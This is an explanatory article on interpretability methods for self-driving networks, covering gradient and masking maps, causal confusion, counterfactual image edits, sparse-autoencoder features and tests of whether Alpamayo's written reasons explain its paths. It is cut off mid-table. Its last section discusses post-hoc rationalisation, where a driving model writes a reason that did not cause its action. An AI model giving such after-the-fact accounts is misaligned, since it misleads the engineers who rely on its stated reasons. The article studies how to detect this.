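Suppose a car approaches a van parked on the right, and the network steers 3 degrees to the left. Let $y$ be the steering angle and $x_i$ the brightness of pixel $i$. A gradient map gives each pixel the value

$$E_i(x)=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i},$$

which is how fast the angle would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network, like those used in training, produces the values for all pixels at once.

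A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, so it can miss parts of the image that the decision depends on. Suppose a score $v$ inside the network rises from 0 to 1 with the evidence for a van, and the steering angle is $y=6\min(v,0.5)$ degrees. The van is in plain view, so $v$ is 0.9. Slightly more or less evidence doesn't change the angle, so the gradient is zero across the van, even though the car would drive straight on without it.

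Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image $\bar x$, often a black one, to the real image:

$$E_i^{\mathrm{IG}}(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images, so the van now gets its full 3 degrees. But the map depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets zero, even when it belongs to a black van.

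Masking means covering part of the image, running the network again and recording how far the output moves. Covering the van reduces the angle from 3 degrees to 0. This measures an actual change in the decision, but it takes a separate run for every region and can miss redundant cues. If the van's shadow alone would also produce the 3 degrees, covering only the van or only the shadow would change nothing, and the map would mark neither. The cover can also affect the output, since a grey rectangle on the road may resemble an obstacle.

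Many networks also compute attention weights as they run. Each image location $i$ gets a score $s_i$, and its weight is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights add up to 1 and control how much information from each location reaches the later layers, but they don't measure how those layers use it. A bush may get a large weight because road signs often stand in that part of the image, but have no effect on the steering.

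### PilotNet and filtered attention

Researchers were making such maps for driving models by 2017. NVIDIA's steering network PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and three more layers that turn the patterns into a steering command. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) averaged the activations at each position in a convolutional layer, which gave one map per layer. They enlarged the top layer's map to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. The final maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars. On a road without lines, they highlighted the cars parked along the edge.

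To test the maps, the researchers widened the marked regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place. They then shifted the background and left the widened regions in place. Across 200 images, shifting the marked regions changed the median steering command nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had much less effect. PilotNet therefore steered mainly by something in those regions. The test can't establish that it steered by the marked objects themselves, because the widened regions included some of their surroundings.

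Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, combined attention with masking. They trained a steering network on 16 hours of driving, with attention weights on a grid of 10 by 20 locations. They grouped the locations with high weights into blobs, masked each blob in turn, and kept only those whose removal made the steering predictions worse. This filter removed 62 per cent of the blobs in one set of recordings and 58 per cent in another. Some of the removed blobs may have been backup cues, but an unfiltered attention map would have been very misleading about what the network used.

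Attention maps are harder to obtain from some newer planners. SparseDrive, an end-to-end model from 2024, computes attention with a fast routine that does not output the attention weights (Guo, Chen and colleagues, *CADET*, 2026).

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down. A map that explains what the network learned should change as this happens. Gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same even after all the trained weights had been replaced. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values soon bore no relation to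 the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised the shuffled labels for over 95 per cent of the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each handwritten digit, as if the shape had determined the answer. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures. So a map that outlines cars and kerbs can look convincing just because cars and kerbs have edges.

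*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects, a task closer to driving. NVIDIA's PilotNet maps would fail part of the first test because their calculation uses only the convolutional layers. Randomising the three layers that produce the steering command would therefore not change the maps.

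### Masking six cameras

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, applied masking to three end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on recorded drives from nuScenes. They divided the six camera images into small patches and searched for a set $S$ that scores highly on

$$F(S)=-\lambda_1\|\hat y(S)-\hat y\|+\lambda_2\|\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\|.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original path, $V$ is the set of all patches, and $\hat y(S)$ is the path when the planner receives only $S$. The first term rewards patches that reproduce the path on their own, and the second rewards patches whose removal changes it. In the van example, the first term would identify the backup cue that simple masking misses, because the shadow alone can produce the swerve.

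The researchers checked their maps by restoring patches in order of importance and measuring how quickly the original path returned. They then deleted the patches in the same order. Their maps clearly beat RISE, an older method based on random masks, on both tests. But the search optimises nearly the same quantities that the tests measure, so part of this advantage is built in. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, also warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the patches and on what replaces the missing pixels.

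The maps gave some warning of errors, because plans that depended on a few small regions tended to be worse. A simple statistical model using three measures of this concentration rated a plan with a predicted collision as riskier than a plan without one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using the number and layout of the objects in the scene instead gave only 55 to 64 per cent. These tests were all open-loop, so a "collision" means that the planned path overlapped a recorded road user.

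Each map also took from 3 minutes (GenAD) to 21 minutes (UniAD) to compute, which is far too slow for use in a moving car. The delay matters less after a crash, when engineers can spend hours on a few important frames.

Evidence for vision-language-action models is more limited. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a seven-camera model and notes that researchers have explored attribution maps less in this kind of model. The maps for one version of the model marked a vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly than the maps for another version. The paper says only that this "may indicate" an additional cue, and a few maps can't support a much stronger conclusion.

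### Braking because the brake light is on

A model that learns from recordings can pick up a cue that accompanies the driver's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this problem, called causal confusion, with two imagined networks. The first receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and learns to brake when the light is on. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered and learns to brake for pedestrians. Both have low training error, but only the second drives well.

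A network can match a driver's braking in almost every frame just by braking whenever the light is on. If the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, the camera records ten frames a second, and the light turns on and off one frame after the brake, the network is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards. It agrees with the driver in 598 of the 600 frames each minute. When the network drives the car, though, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the network never starts to brake.

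De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games by displaying the player's previous move on the screen. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting an expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the game GTA V. A network given the car's past positions did better on recorded data than one without them, but drove only 54 per cent as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

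In a frame where the car is braking, an attribution map would probably reveal the model's reliance on the brake light. Covering the lit lamp stops the braking, so a masking map marks the lamp, which would make any engineer suspicious. But an investigation usually starts from the frame in which the car failed to brake, with a pedestrian ahead and the lamp off. Covering either the unlit lamp or the pedestrian changes almost nothing, so the map is nearly blank, or full of noise if the software rescales it to make the largest value bright. The engineer therefore also needs maps of frames in which the car did brake.

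The cue may also lie outside the image. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two common forms of causal confusion, a problem it calls "a standing hazard of imitation learning". A network that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that receives earlier observations may learn to repeat its last action.

In *Driving on Memory* (2026), Löwens, Funke and Condurache replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored features from up to ten earlier drives past the same place, and retrained the planner to use them. With no view of current traffic, it scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 with live cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features. It even stopped at red lights that were not visible to it. In most of the stops at lights and crossings that the researchers examined, the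 car's initial speed and acceleration showed that the human driver was braking, much as a brake light on the dashboard would.

The score fell much further on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer drives. Because the researchers retrained the planner, their experiment shows a weakness of NAVSIM but can't establish what DrivoR uses when its cameras work. It does show that a map of the camera image can leave out a decisive cue, so engineers should also test the effect of changing the speed, acceleration and route instruction.

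### Looking for an unknown cue

The brake light is easy to recognise as a false cue once someone points it out. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether maps help people who don't know what to look for. They planted false cues in training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of one age group, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images produced the associated answer more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened no more than 10 per cent of the time.

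For images with the tag, the table shows how similar each method's maps are to an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical.

| Method | X-rays, network uses tag | X-rays, network ignores tag | Dog photos, network uses tag | Dog photos, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
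| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. The maps mark the tag whether the network uses it or ignores it. On the dog photos, the gradient map is closer to the ideal for the sound network than for the faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

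The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without any explanation, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not people had been warned about false cues. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell below 3 only among people who had been warned and used a method that tests concepts chosen in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of comparing explanations and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some of them can expose unknown cues.

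Engineers who don't know the cue can partly compensate by ruling out objects that shouldn't matter. Guo and colleagues remove each detected object from a planner's input, measure how far the path moves, and check from the object's position and speed whether it could affect the car. They first tested this on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner that they had designed to brake for mailboxes and billboards. Flagging objects by their influence on the path alone found 92 per cent of the wrongly used objects, but only 34 per cent of the flagged objects were wrongly used, because real hazards influence the path too. Adding the physical check raised that share to 95 per cent and still found 89 per cent of the wrongly used objects.

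They then examined SparseDrive on 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, a relevant object moved the path 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one, but the most influential irrelevant object in a frame moved it about as much as an average relevant one. This second comparison makes the planner look worse than it is, because it sets the largest of dozens of values against an average, but it still gives engineers specific objects to investigate. The method can flag only objects the planner has detected, so it would miss a shadow or a building facade.

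### Changing the scene

Masking shows that a region matters, but not what change there would make the car act differently. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to a scene that alters the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) discusses how to modify the scene so that a stopped car "keeps driving on instead of stopping". If turning a red light green is enough, the car probably stopped for the light. An engineer who finds that removing a mailbox has the same effect has found an error.

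For a driving policy $\pi$ and an image $x$, the task is to find

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad |\pi(x')-\pi(x)|\ge\delta\ \text{ and } x' \text{ is plausible},$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $\delta$ is the smallest difference in the decision that counts. *CounterFlow* (2026) lists the same conditions, that the new image must be close to the original, plausible and able to change the prediction. Without the plausibility condition, the answer is often faint noise, like the slightly altered traffic signs that a verifier found, and an engineer learns little from that about the street.

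To keep the image plausible, researchers search with a generator $g$, a network that turns a short code $z$ into a picture. They start from the code $z_0$ of the original image and minimise

$$\|\pi(g(z))-y^*\|^2+\lambda\|z-z_0\|^2,$$

where $y^*$ is the decision they want to see. An early method for driving scenes, STEEX, changed the appearance of a scene but kept its layout, and its successor OCTET could also move objects. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, use diffusion models, which build images by gradually removing noise, to explain networks whose output is a number, as a steering angle is. Their images revealed false cues, though in pictures of faces and artificial data rather than traffic.

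Engineers can also choose the change themselves and have a general-purpose image editor make it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a vision-language model proposed suitable edits for 615 of 1,000 recorded scenes, including 193 lights changed from green to red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In the examples presented as successful, such edits shortened the planned path or added braking. The paper also measures how internal features from a sparse autoencoder respond to the edits. Chosen edits test cues that someone already suspects, while a search can also find unsuspected ones if the generator can draw them.

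An unrealistic edit can make part of an image seem less or more important to the car's decision than it is. If the editor removes a pedestrian but leaves her shadow, the car may still brake, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the pedestrian didn't matter. If the editor turns a light red but also smears the lorry ahead, the car may brake for the smear, and the engineer may wrongly attribute the braking to the light. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that such edits "can fail silently". For that paper, two people inspected every edited image to confirm that the intended change was complete, nothing else had changed and the result looked real. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), which adds hazards to real scenes, uses an automated reviewer for similar checks.

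Even an edit that looks perfect to people may contain traces that affect the network. To control for this, engineers can have the editor repaint the same patch without changing what it shows. If the car brakes in 80 of 100 scenes when the editor turns the light red, but also in 30 when it only repaints the light, the engineers can attribute only about 50 of the 80 to the red light.

Inputs that are left unedited can also distort the result. If an edit turns a green light red, the speed history still comes from a driver who saw green, and a planner that relies heavily on speed may drive on. Experiments that remove the object a model gives as its reason have the same problem. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object but leaves the speed history unchanged.

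If masking and a realistic edit both point to the mailbox, the engineer can be fairly confident that the car's braking depends on it, but she still doesn't know why. The drivers in the recordings may have slowed down near mailboxes because many mailboxes stood close to junctions. In that case she needs recordings in which mailboxes and junctions appear separately, or a training method such as *CausalVAD* (2026), which tries to stop planners from learning such associations. Or the network may confuse a mailbox with a child standing at the kerb and have to learn the difference. Both faults could produce the same map and the same edited image, so she can choose a remedy only by examining the training data or the activations between the image and the path.

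## Tracing errors to stages and features inside the network

Jointly trained end-to-end models detect objects in the image, predict how each will move, and map the lanes before planning a path. After a failure, an engineer can check these intermediate outputs for mistakes, correct them, and see which correction prevents the failure.

### Replacing outputs with the truth

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, and the pedestrian is missing from the logged object list. The omission may have caused the crash, but the car might have driven on even if the pedestrian had been listed. To check, the engineer reruns the scene with the pedestrian added to the list at the true position and everything else unchanged. If the car now brakes, the omission caused the crash. If it doesn't, she can replace only the predicted motion of the listed objects with their actual motion,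 and then correct the list and the predictions together.

| Output replaced with the truth | Only detection is faulty | Detection and prediction are faulty | Planner ignores both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| Object list | Car brakes | Crash | Crash |
| Predicted motion | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| Both | Car brakes | Car brakes | Crash |

When both stages are faulty, replacing one output at a time is misleading. Suppose the prediction stage always predicts that people on the kerb will stay there. Adding the missing pedestrian to the object list doesn't help, because the planner is still told that the pedestrian will stand still. Correcting only the predictions doesn't help either, because they cover only listed objects. An engineer who stops there may wrongly blame the planner. Trying every combination of replacements avoids this mistake and takes only eight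 runs for three outputs.

Small errors can mislead in the opposite way. If detection places the pedestrian slightly too far away and prediction slightly underestimates the pedestrian's speed, correcting either error alone may leave the car just enough room to stop, so each can seem to be the whole cause.

A stage can also work properly and still produce a wrong output because its input was wrong, so *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes faulty modules from faulty outputs. *MoDitector* (2025), a testing method for modular systems, checks the planned path against the objects that earlier stages detected, so that a pedestrian missing from the planner's input isn't counted as a planner error. Measuring each stage's accuracy can't substitute for replacing its outputs, because some perception errors that look harmless on common measures still make a planner fail, as *Attacking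 Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes.

### Replacing the planner

An engineer can also replace a whole stage. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaced the learned planner of the end-to-end model UniAD with sixteen textbook ones and kept its perception stages unchanged. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that builds realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those. In one scenario, a car stood still 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds, while the textbook planner used UniAD's detection of the car to go round it.

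Look concludes that the planner caused those 31 crashes. This is probably right for most of them, but the two planners drive differently, so the cameras soon record different images. UniAD's perception may have failed only on the path its own planner took. Perception did not necessarily cause the other 151 crashes either. The textbook planner also has weaknesses, and some of the added cars steer straight at the car under test.

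*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports that giving VAD, an end-to-end model, true scene information in place of its learned perception raised its average driving score only from 44.31 to 48.76. Changing its internal design and training while keeping the learned perception raised the score to 56.38. Perception was therefore not VAD's main weakness on this benchmark, though an average can't show what caused any particular crash.

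### Information that bypasses the readable outputs

Correcting an output can change the path only if the planner uses that output. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) compares several jointly trained designs. OccNet's planner works from the final readable outputs, while the planners in UniAD and VAD also use embeddings from earlier stages. In the paper's own design, the network produces the object, motion and map outputs alongside the path, and the planner doesn't use them. The developer can therefore switch them off while the car drives, and correcting them can't prevent a crash.

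A planner may also make little use of a readable output that it does receive. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a model whose planner received an obstacle list and a map directly from the simulator, together with learned features that describe the scene from above. Removing one input at a time had very different effects on the driving score:

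| Input removed | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Learned features of the scene from above | 51.66 |
| Traffic-light states | 49.74 |

The researchers randomly hid some inputs during training, which may have taught the model to manage without the obstacle list. If an engineer adds a missing pedestrian to the list in a model like this, the output may not change. The engineer may then blame the planner, even though the pedestrian was also missing from the learned features. *MAP* (2025) describes a similar problem with maps, which end-to-end planners underuse and developers rarely check for correctness.

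The engineer would have to correct the learned features directly, but these are unlabelled numbers, and nobody knows their correct values. Engineers therefore need a way to interpret the features before they can correct them. *EMPERROR* (2024) tests planners by adding realistic errors to object boxes, and leaves extending the method to learned features for future work.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

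A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as lane markings and parked lorries, because networks represent more things than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_j$, called features, each multiplied by a strength $z_j$. Training minimises

$$\Big\|x-\sum_j z_j d_j\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|.$$

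The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Many recent versions drop the second term and instead keep only the $k$ largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

The sparsity condition selects among combinations of features that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose there are only two activations and three features: $(1,0)$ for a car ahead, $(0,1)$ for a red light and $(0.6,0.8)$ for a stop sign. The activations $(3,4)$ could mean a car ahead with strength 3 and a red light with strength 4, or a stop sign with strength 5. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparsity condition selects the stop sign, which uses one feature instead of two. If the scene really contained a car and a red light, the autoencoder would give the wrong answer with no reconstruction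 error.

The features come without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the scenes in which it is strongest and look for what those scenes have in common. They may also compute an attribution map for that feature alone. The name is a hypothesis, because a feature that is strongest when the vehicle is following another car might represent that car, its brake lights or a queue at a junction.

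To test whether a feature matters, researchers change its strength from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ and let the rest of the driving model run on the altered activations:

$$x'=x+(z_j'-z_j)\,d_j.$$

Setting $z_j'$ to zero switches the feature off, and a larger value strengthens it. If the planned path changes, the later layers use the feature's direction. A feature can be very strong in a scene without affecting the path.

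### Three features in GTRS

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad, on recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. Both models score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each criterion, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. The researchers put a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring. For GTRS, they compared twelve versions and chose one with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time.

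Several features were strongest when a car was ahead, and differed in their response to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. When the researchers removed iPad's rear camera, none of the model's features changed, and they found that the camera had no measurable influence on the output. This is useful for understanding what the model ignores, although they don't connect it to any crash.

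They then replaced features with their average values, one at a time, and measured how the scores changed. Feature 58, a "car ahead" feature, influenced the traffic-light score. The researchers' explanation is that a close car ahead often means a junction, so the model learned to use the car as a sign of traffic lights. But the paths that GTRS chose already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, so this association could explain almost no errors.

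In the main intervention, the researchers switched off three features. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it.

| Score, from 0 to 1 | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
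| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score is also higher than the original model's 0.524 without an autoencoder. Motzkus and Bernhard present switching off the three features as a correction that needs no retraining, and on this benchmark it was one. They don't say what the features represent, though, or report what happens when they switch off three random ones. That comparison matters because imperfect reconstruction alone can evidently improve the score. Another of their autoencoders, with 1,024 features, raised it from 0.524 to 0.552 with no features switched off.

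The car also made less progress, which suggests a simpler explanation, that it was driving more cautiously. A more cautious car leaves the road less often and hits fewer things, whatever caused the original errors. So although the study corrected errors on average and found a suspicious correlate in feature 58, it did not locate the cause of any error.

### Route, speed and a 3.44 per cent improvement

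*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* examines a small planner built for the study. The planner receives the front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a route instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. The researchers trained the planner on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public driving data, then trained an autoencoder with 384 features on the planner's last internal layer.

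They grouped features that tended to be active together and found four clusters, corresponding to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The most active cluster matched the route instruction in 98.3 per cent of scenes, but the planner receives that instruction as an input, which makes the match less impressive. The accuracies for each direction (99.8 per cent for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right) imply that between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes are straight driving, so always guessing "straight" would also do well.

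To check whether the features depend on the camera at all, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the network, pairing each with every combination of three instructions and two past motions. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about 33 per cent of the variation in the features, and instruction and past motion accounted for the rest.

Turning features up changed the driving in consistent ways. Feature 137, for example, increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. The researchers compared these effects with the features' responses to edited images, in which a light turned red or a pedestrian or stop sign appeared. If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should grow stronger after such an edit, and turning it up should make the car brake. The direction of a feature's response matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61 per cent of cases, compared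 with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in braking. The researchers acknowledge that some features that respond to the image "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

The 3.44 per cent improvement came from a different experiment, on the planner's scoring step. The researchers attribute most of the planner's error to this step, since the path it chose ranked only 16.7th out of 50 on average. They trained a small extra network, an adapter, to predict the error in each score from the autoencoder's features. Correcting the scores with these predictions improved the average rank to 15.6 and reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's path by 3.44 per cent, or about 5 centimetres.

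Most of this gain didn't depend on the autoencoder. An adapter that received the ordinary activations reduced the error by 2.74 per cent, and one with an encoder of the same size that started untrained and learned during the task reduced it by 2.86 per cent. The sparse features added less than one percentage point, or about a centimetre. They may make useful information easier to extract, as the researchers argue, but nobody corrected a faulty feature. The study traced much of the error to one stage, the scorer, and corrected a little of it. It also found features that correlated with route and speed, and some ways to control braking through features, but it didn't identify a feature that caused a particular failure.

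### Edits that prevent simulated crashes

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 16 cases in which a four-second plan from one of two larger models, SimWAM and DriveLaW, would hit a vehicle. Their version of the autoencoder treats small groups of directions, called blocks, as single features. For each case, they searched for a change to one or two blocks that would prevent the collision.

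The researchers found such an edit in 15 cases. Both models start their plans from random noise, so they repeated each case twice with new noise. In 11 cases, the edit prevented an at-fault collision in all three runs. In six of those, the car also passed every check on road position, direction, comfort and progress.

In one case, Tao and colleagues changed a block that responds to the rear of cars, and SimWAM slowed down in time to avoid a truck. Three random changes within the same block, a useful control, didn't prevent the crash. They suggest that information about the truck originally had too little influence on the car's timing. But the results fit equally well with the change acting as a general command to slow down. The researchers had chosen its direction because it slowed the car in another scene, and it still worked when applied only outside the truck's part of the image. It was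 also about ten times as large as the original activations.

Searching through many edits can also turn up one that prevents a crash by luck. The first shortlist for SimWAM had 96 blocks. If editing each block had an independent 5 per cent chance of preventing a given crash by luck, at least one edit would succeed 99 per cent of the time. Repeating the run with new noise doesn't remove this bias, because the scene is the same. The researchers call the results preliminary and leave tests on unseen scenes to future work.

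### How far to trust the features

Even a very accurate reconstruction can lose information that matters for driving. One of Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoders for GTRS reproduced 98 per cent of the variation in the activations, yet the model's driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.418. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of robot models in which averaging the activations over all positions destroyed information the actions needed, even though the reconstruction was good.

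On Tao and colleagues' models, ordinary sparse autoencoders captured only 58 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the new method captured 67 to 86 per cent. Because both methods miss some of the variation, the researchers edit a block by adding only the change to the original activations. This prevents the edit from damaging the part that was missed, but if the cause of an error lies there, researchers still can't find it with the autoencoder.

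The features can also change with the autoencoder. Motzkus and Bernhard found that larger versions spread information about the car's own motion over more features and smaller ones separated it poorly, so they compromised on a medium size. In the study of the Waymo data, a different grouping method put 94.3 per cent of the features into the same clusters. This agreement supports the clusters, but the researchers trained the autoencoder from only one random starting point, so they don't know whether feature 137 would appear again from another.

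Another weak point is that people name features by looking at pictures. Motzkus and Bernhard combine several naming methods and concede that not every feature has a clear meaning. Tao and colleagues instead compared their blocks with labelled regions of the image, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. The block in the truck example was the best match for cars in its layer, but scored only 0.38. Blocks for roads scored up to about 0.7, but the average for traffic lights in one set of tests was 0.05, which would give little help to an engineer investigating a missed red light.

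Small models are easier to study. The single-camera planner's developers kept it simple to isolate the part that plans, and they say that planners with several cameras or lidar remain unexplored. Tao and colleagues show that the method can run on larger networks, but they examined only three layers in each, and an error could arise in any of the others.

### What would count as locating an error

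Preventing a known crash by changing a feature is too weak a test of whether that feature caused it. Pulling the handbrake can also prevent a crash that the handbrake didn't cause. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot models, sets a better minimum by counting a feature as part of the mechanism only if changing it produces the expected effect when the robot acts. To locate an error, an engineer should also be able to predict new failures from the supposed cause and then prevent them by changing it. None of the three autoencoder studies did this.

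Feature 58 in GTRS would be a good candidate. If the model treats a car ahead as a sign that it is obeying the traffic lights, it should run a red light more often when the car ahead does so. The engineer would write down this prediction, the feature, and the size of the edit before anyone runs the new scenes. She would then create 100 scenes in which a car ahead runs a red light and 100 matching scenes with a red light and no car ahead.

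Suppose the model runs the light in 40 of the first 100 scenes and 4 of the second 100. The prediction was right, but the car ahead could be influencing the model through some other feature. So she switches off feature 58 in the 40 failures, and the model now stops in 32 of them. Edits of the same size to random features make it stop in only 5. She also checks that the edit doesn't just make the car brake more. If the model still drives through all of 300 green lights with the feature off, she can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the edit causes unnecessary stops at fewer than about 1 per cent of such lights.

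These results would locate the error in the network, at least for this kind of scene. To fix the error, she could retrain the model with more recordings of cars running red lights and rerun the 200 scenes. Retraining may change what feature 58 represents, so she would judge the fix by whether the model stops.

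## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its driving

Researchers have to guess what a sparse autoencoder's features mean, but a vision-language-action model writes out a reason for its path in plain words. That reason may not have influenced the path, because the model learns both to write reasons and to steer from examples, and it can learn the two without connecting them. Suppose a car hits a cyclist, and the model's stated reason at that moment was that nothing ahead needed attention. The model may still have detected the cyclist, so an engineer can't conclude from the stated reason alone that detection failed.

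### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

Several groups have run such tests on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. The company describes an early version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model converts the car's recent motion and images from several cameras into tokens, the units a language model works with. A language model called Cosmos-Reason then writes a short piece of reasoning, one token at a time, followed by a coarse path. A second network, the action expert, turns this output into 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

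If $x$ stands for the images and past motion, $z$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the path, the model works in two steps:

$$p(z,a\mid x)=p(z\mid x)\,p(a\mid z,x).$$

The path can depend on the reasoning $z$, but it can also depend directly on the images. When the car drives, the model generates $z$ from $x$, the images and past motion, so $z$ contains no information about the scene that $x$ lacks. The action expert could therefore learn to predict the path without using $z$.

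BDD-X, an early dataset for training models on explanations, was released in 2018 with a small set that people wrote for drivers' behaviour. Later projects used language models to produce many more. NVIDIA found that such explanations were often vague or mentioned irrelevant things like sunny weather. In one example, the car went straight on despite an instruction to turn left, and the explanation suggested that the instruction "might be for a later point".

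NVIDIA defined seven decisions about speed and eight about steering for its own Chain of Causation dataset. Each label contains at most one decision of each kind, plus the factors that led to the decisions. A typical result is a sentence about nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane.

NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. Reinforcement learning raised the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, by 45 per cent and its consistency with the car's actions by 37 per cent.

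These figures suggest that training with reasoning helps the model drive, but they don't show how. Training on the labels may have made the network better at detecting cyclists and traffic lights, which could improve its driving even if it didn't use the sentence when planning. The improved consistency doesn't show that the sentence affects the path either, since the two can agree because both come from the same images.

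### Three ways a reason can accompany a path

Suppose Alpamayo slows the car and generates a sentence giving a cyclist as the reason. That sentence may have caused the network to plan a slower path, or the network may have used the images to produce the sentence and the path independently. The slowdown may also have been determined before the first word was generated, perhaps because the car was already braking, and the network then produced a justification to fit. Tang and colleagues call this last possibility, known as post-hoc rationalisation, the core risk of models that describe a scene in words before they act.

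Researchers can help distinguish these cases by replacing the sentence without changing the images, or by removing the cyclist from the images and letting the model write a new sentence.

| How the sentence and path arise | Replace the sentence | Remove the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence leads to the path | Path changes | Both change |
| Both come separately from the images | Path stays the same | Both change |
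| The path comes first, for another reason | Path stays the same | Sentence changes, path stays the same |

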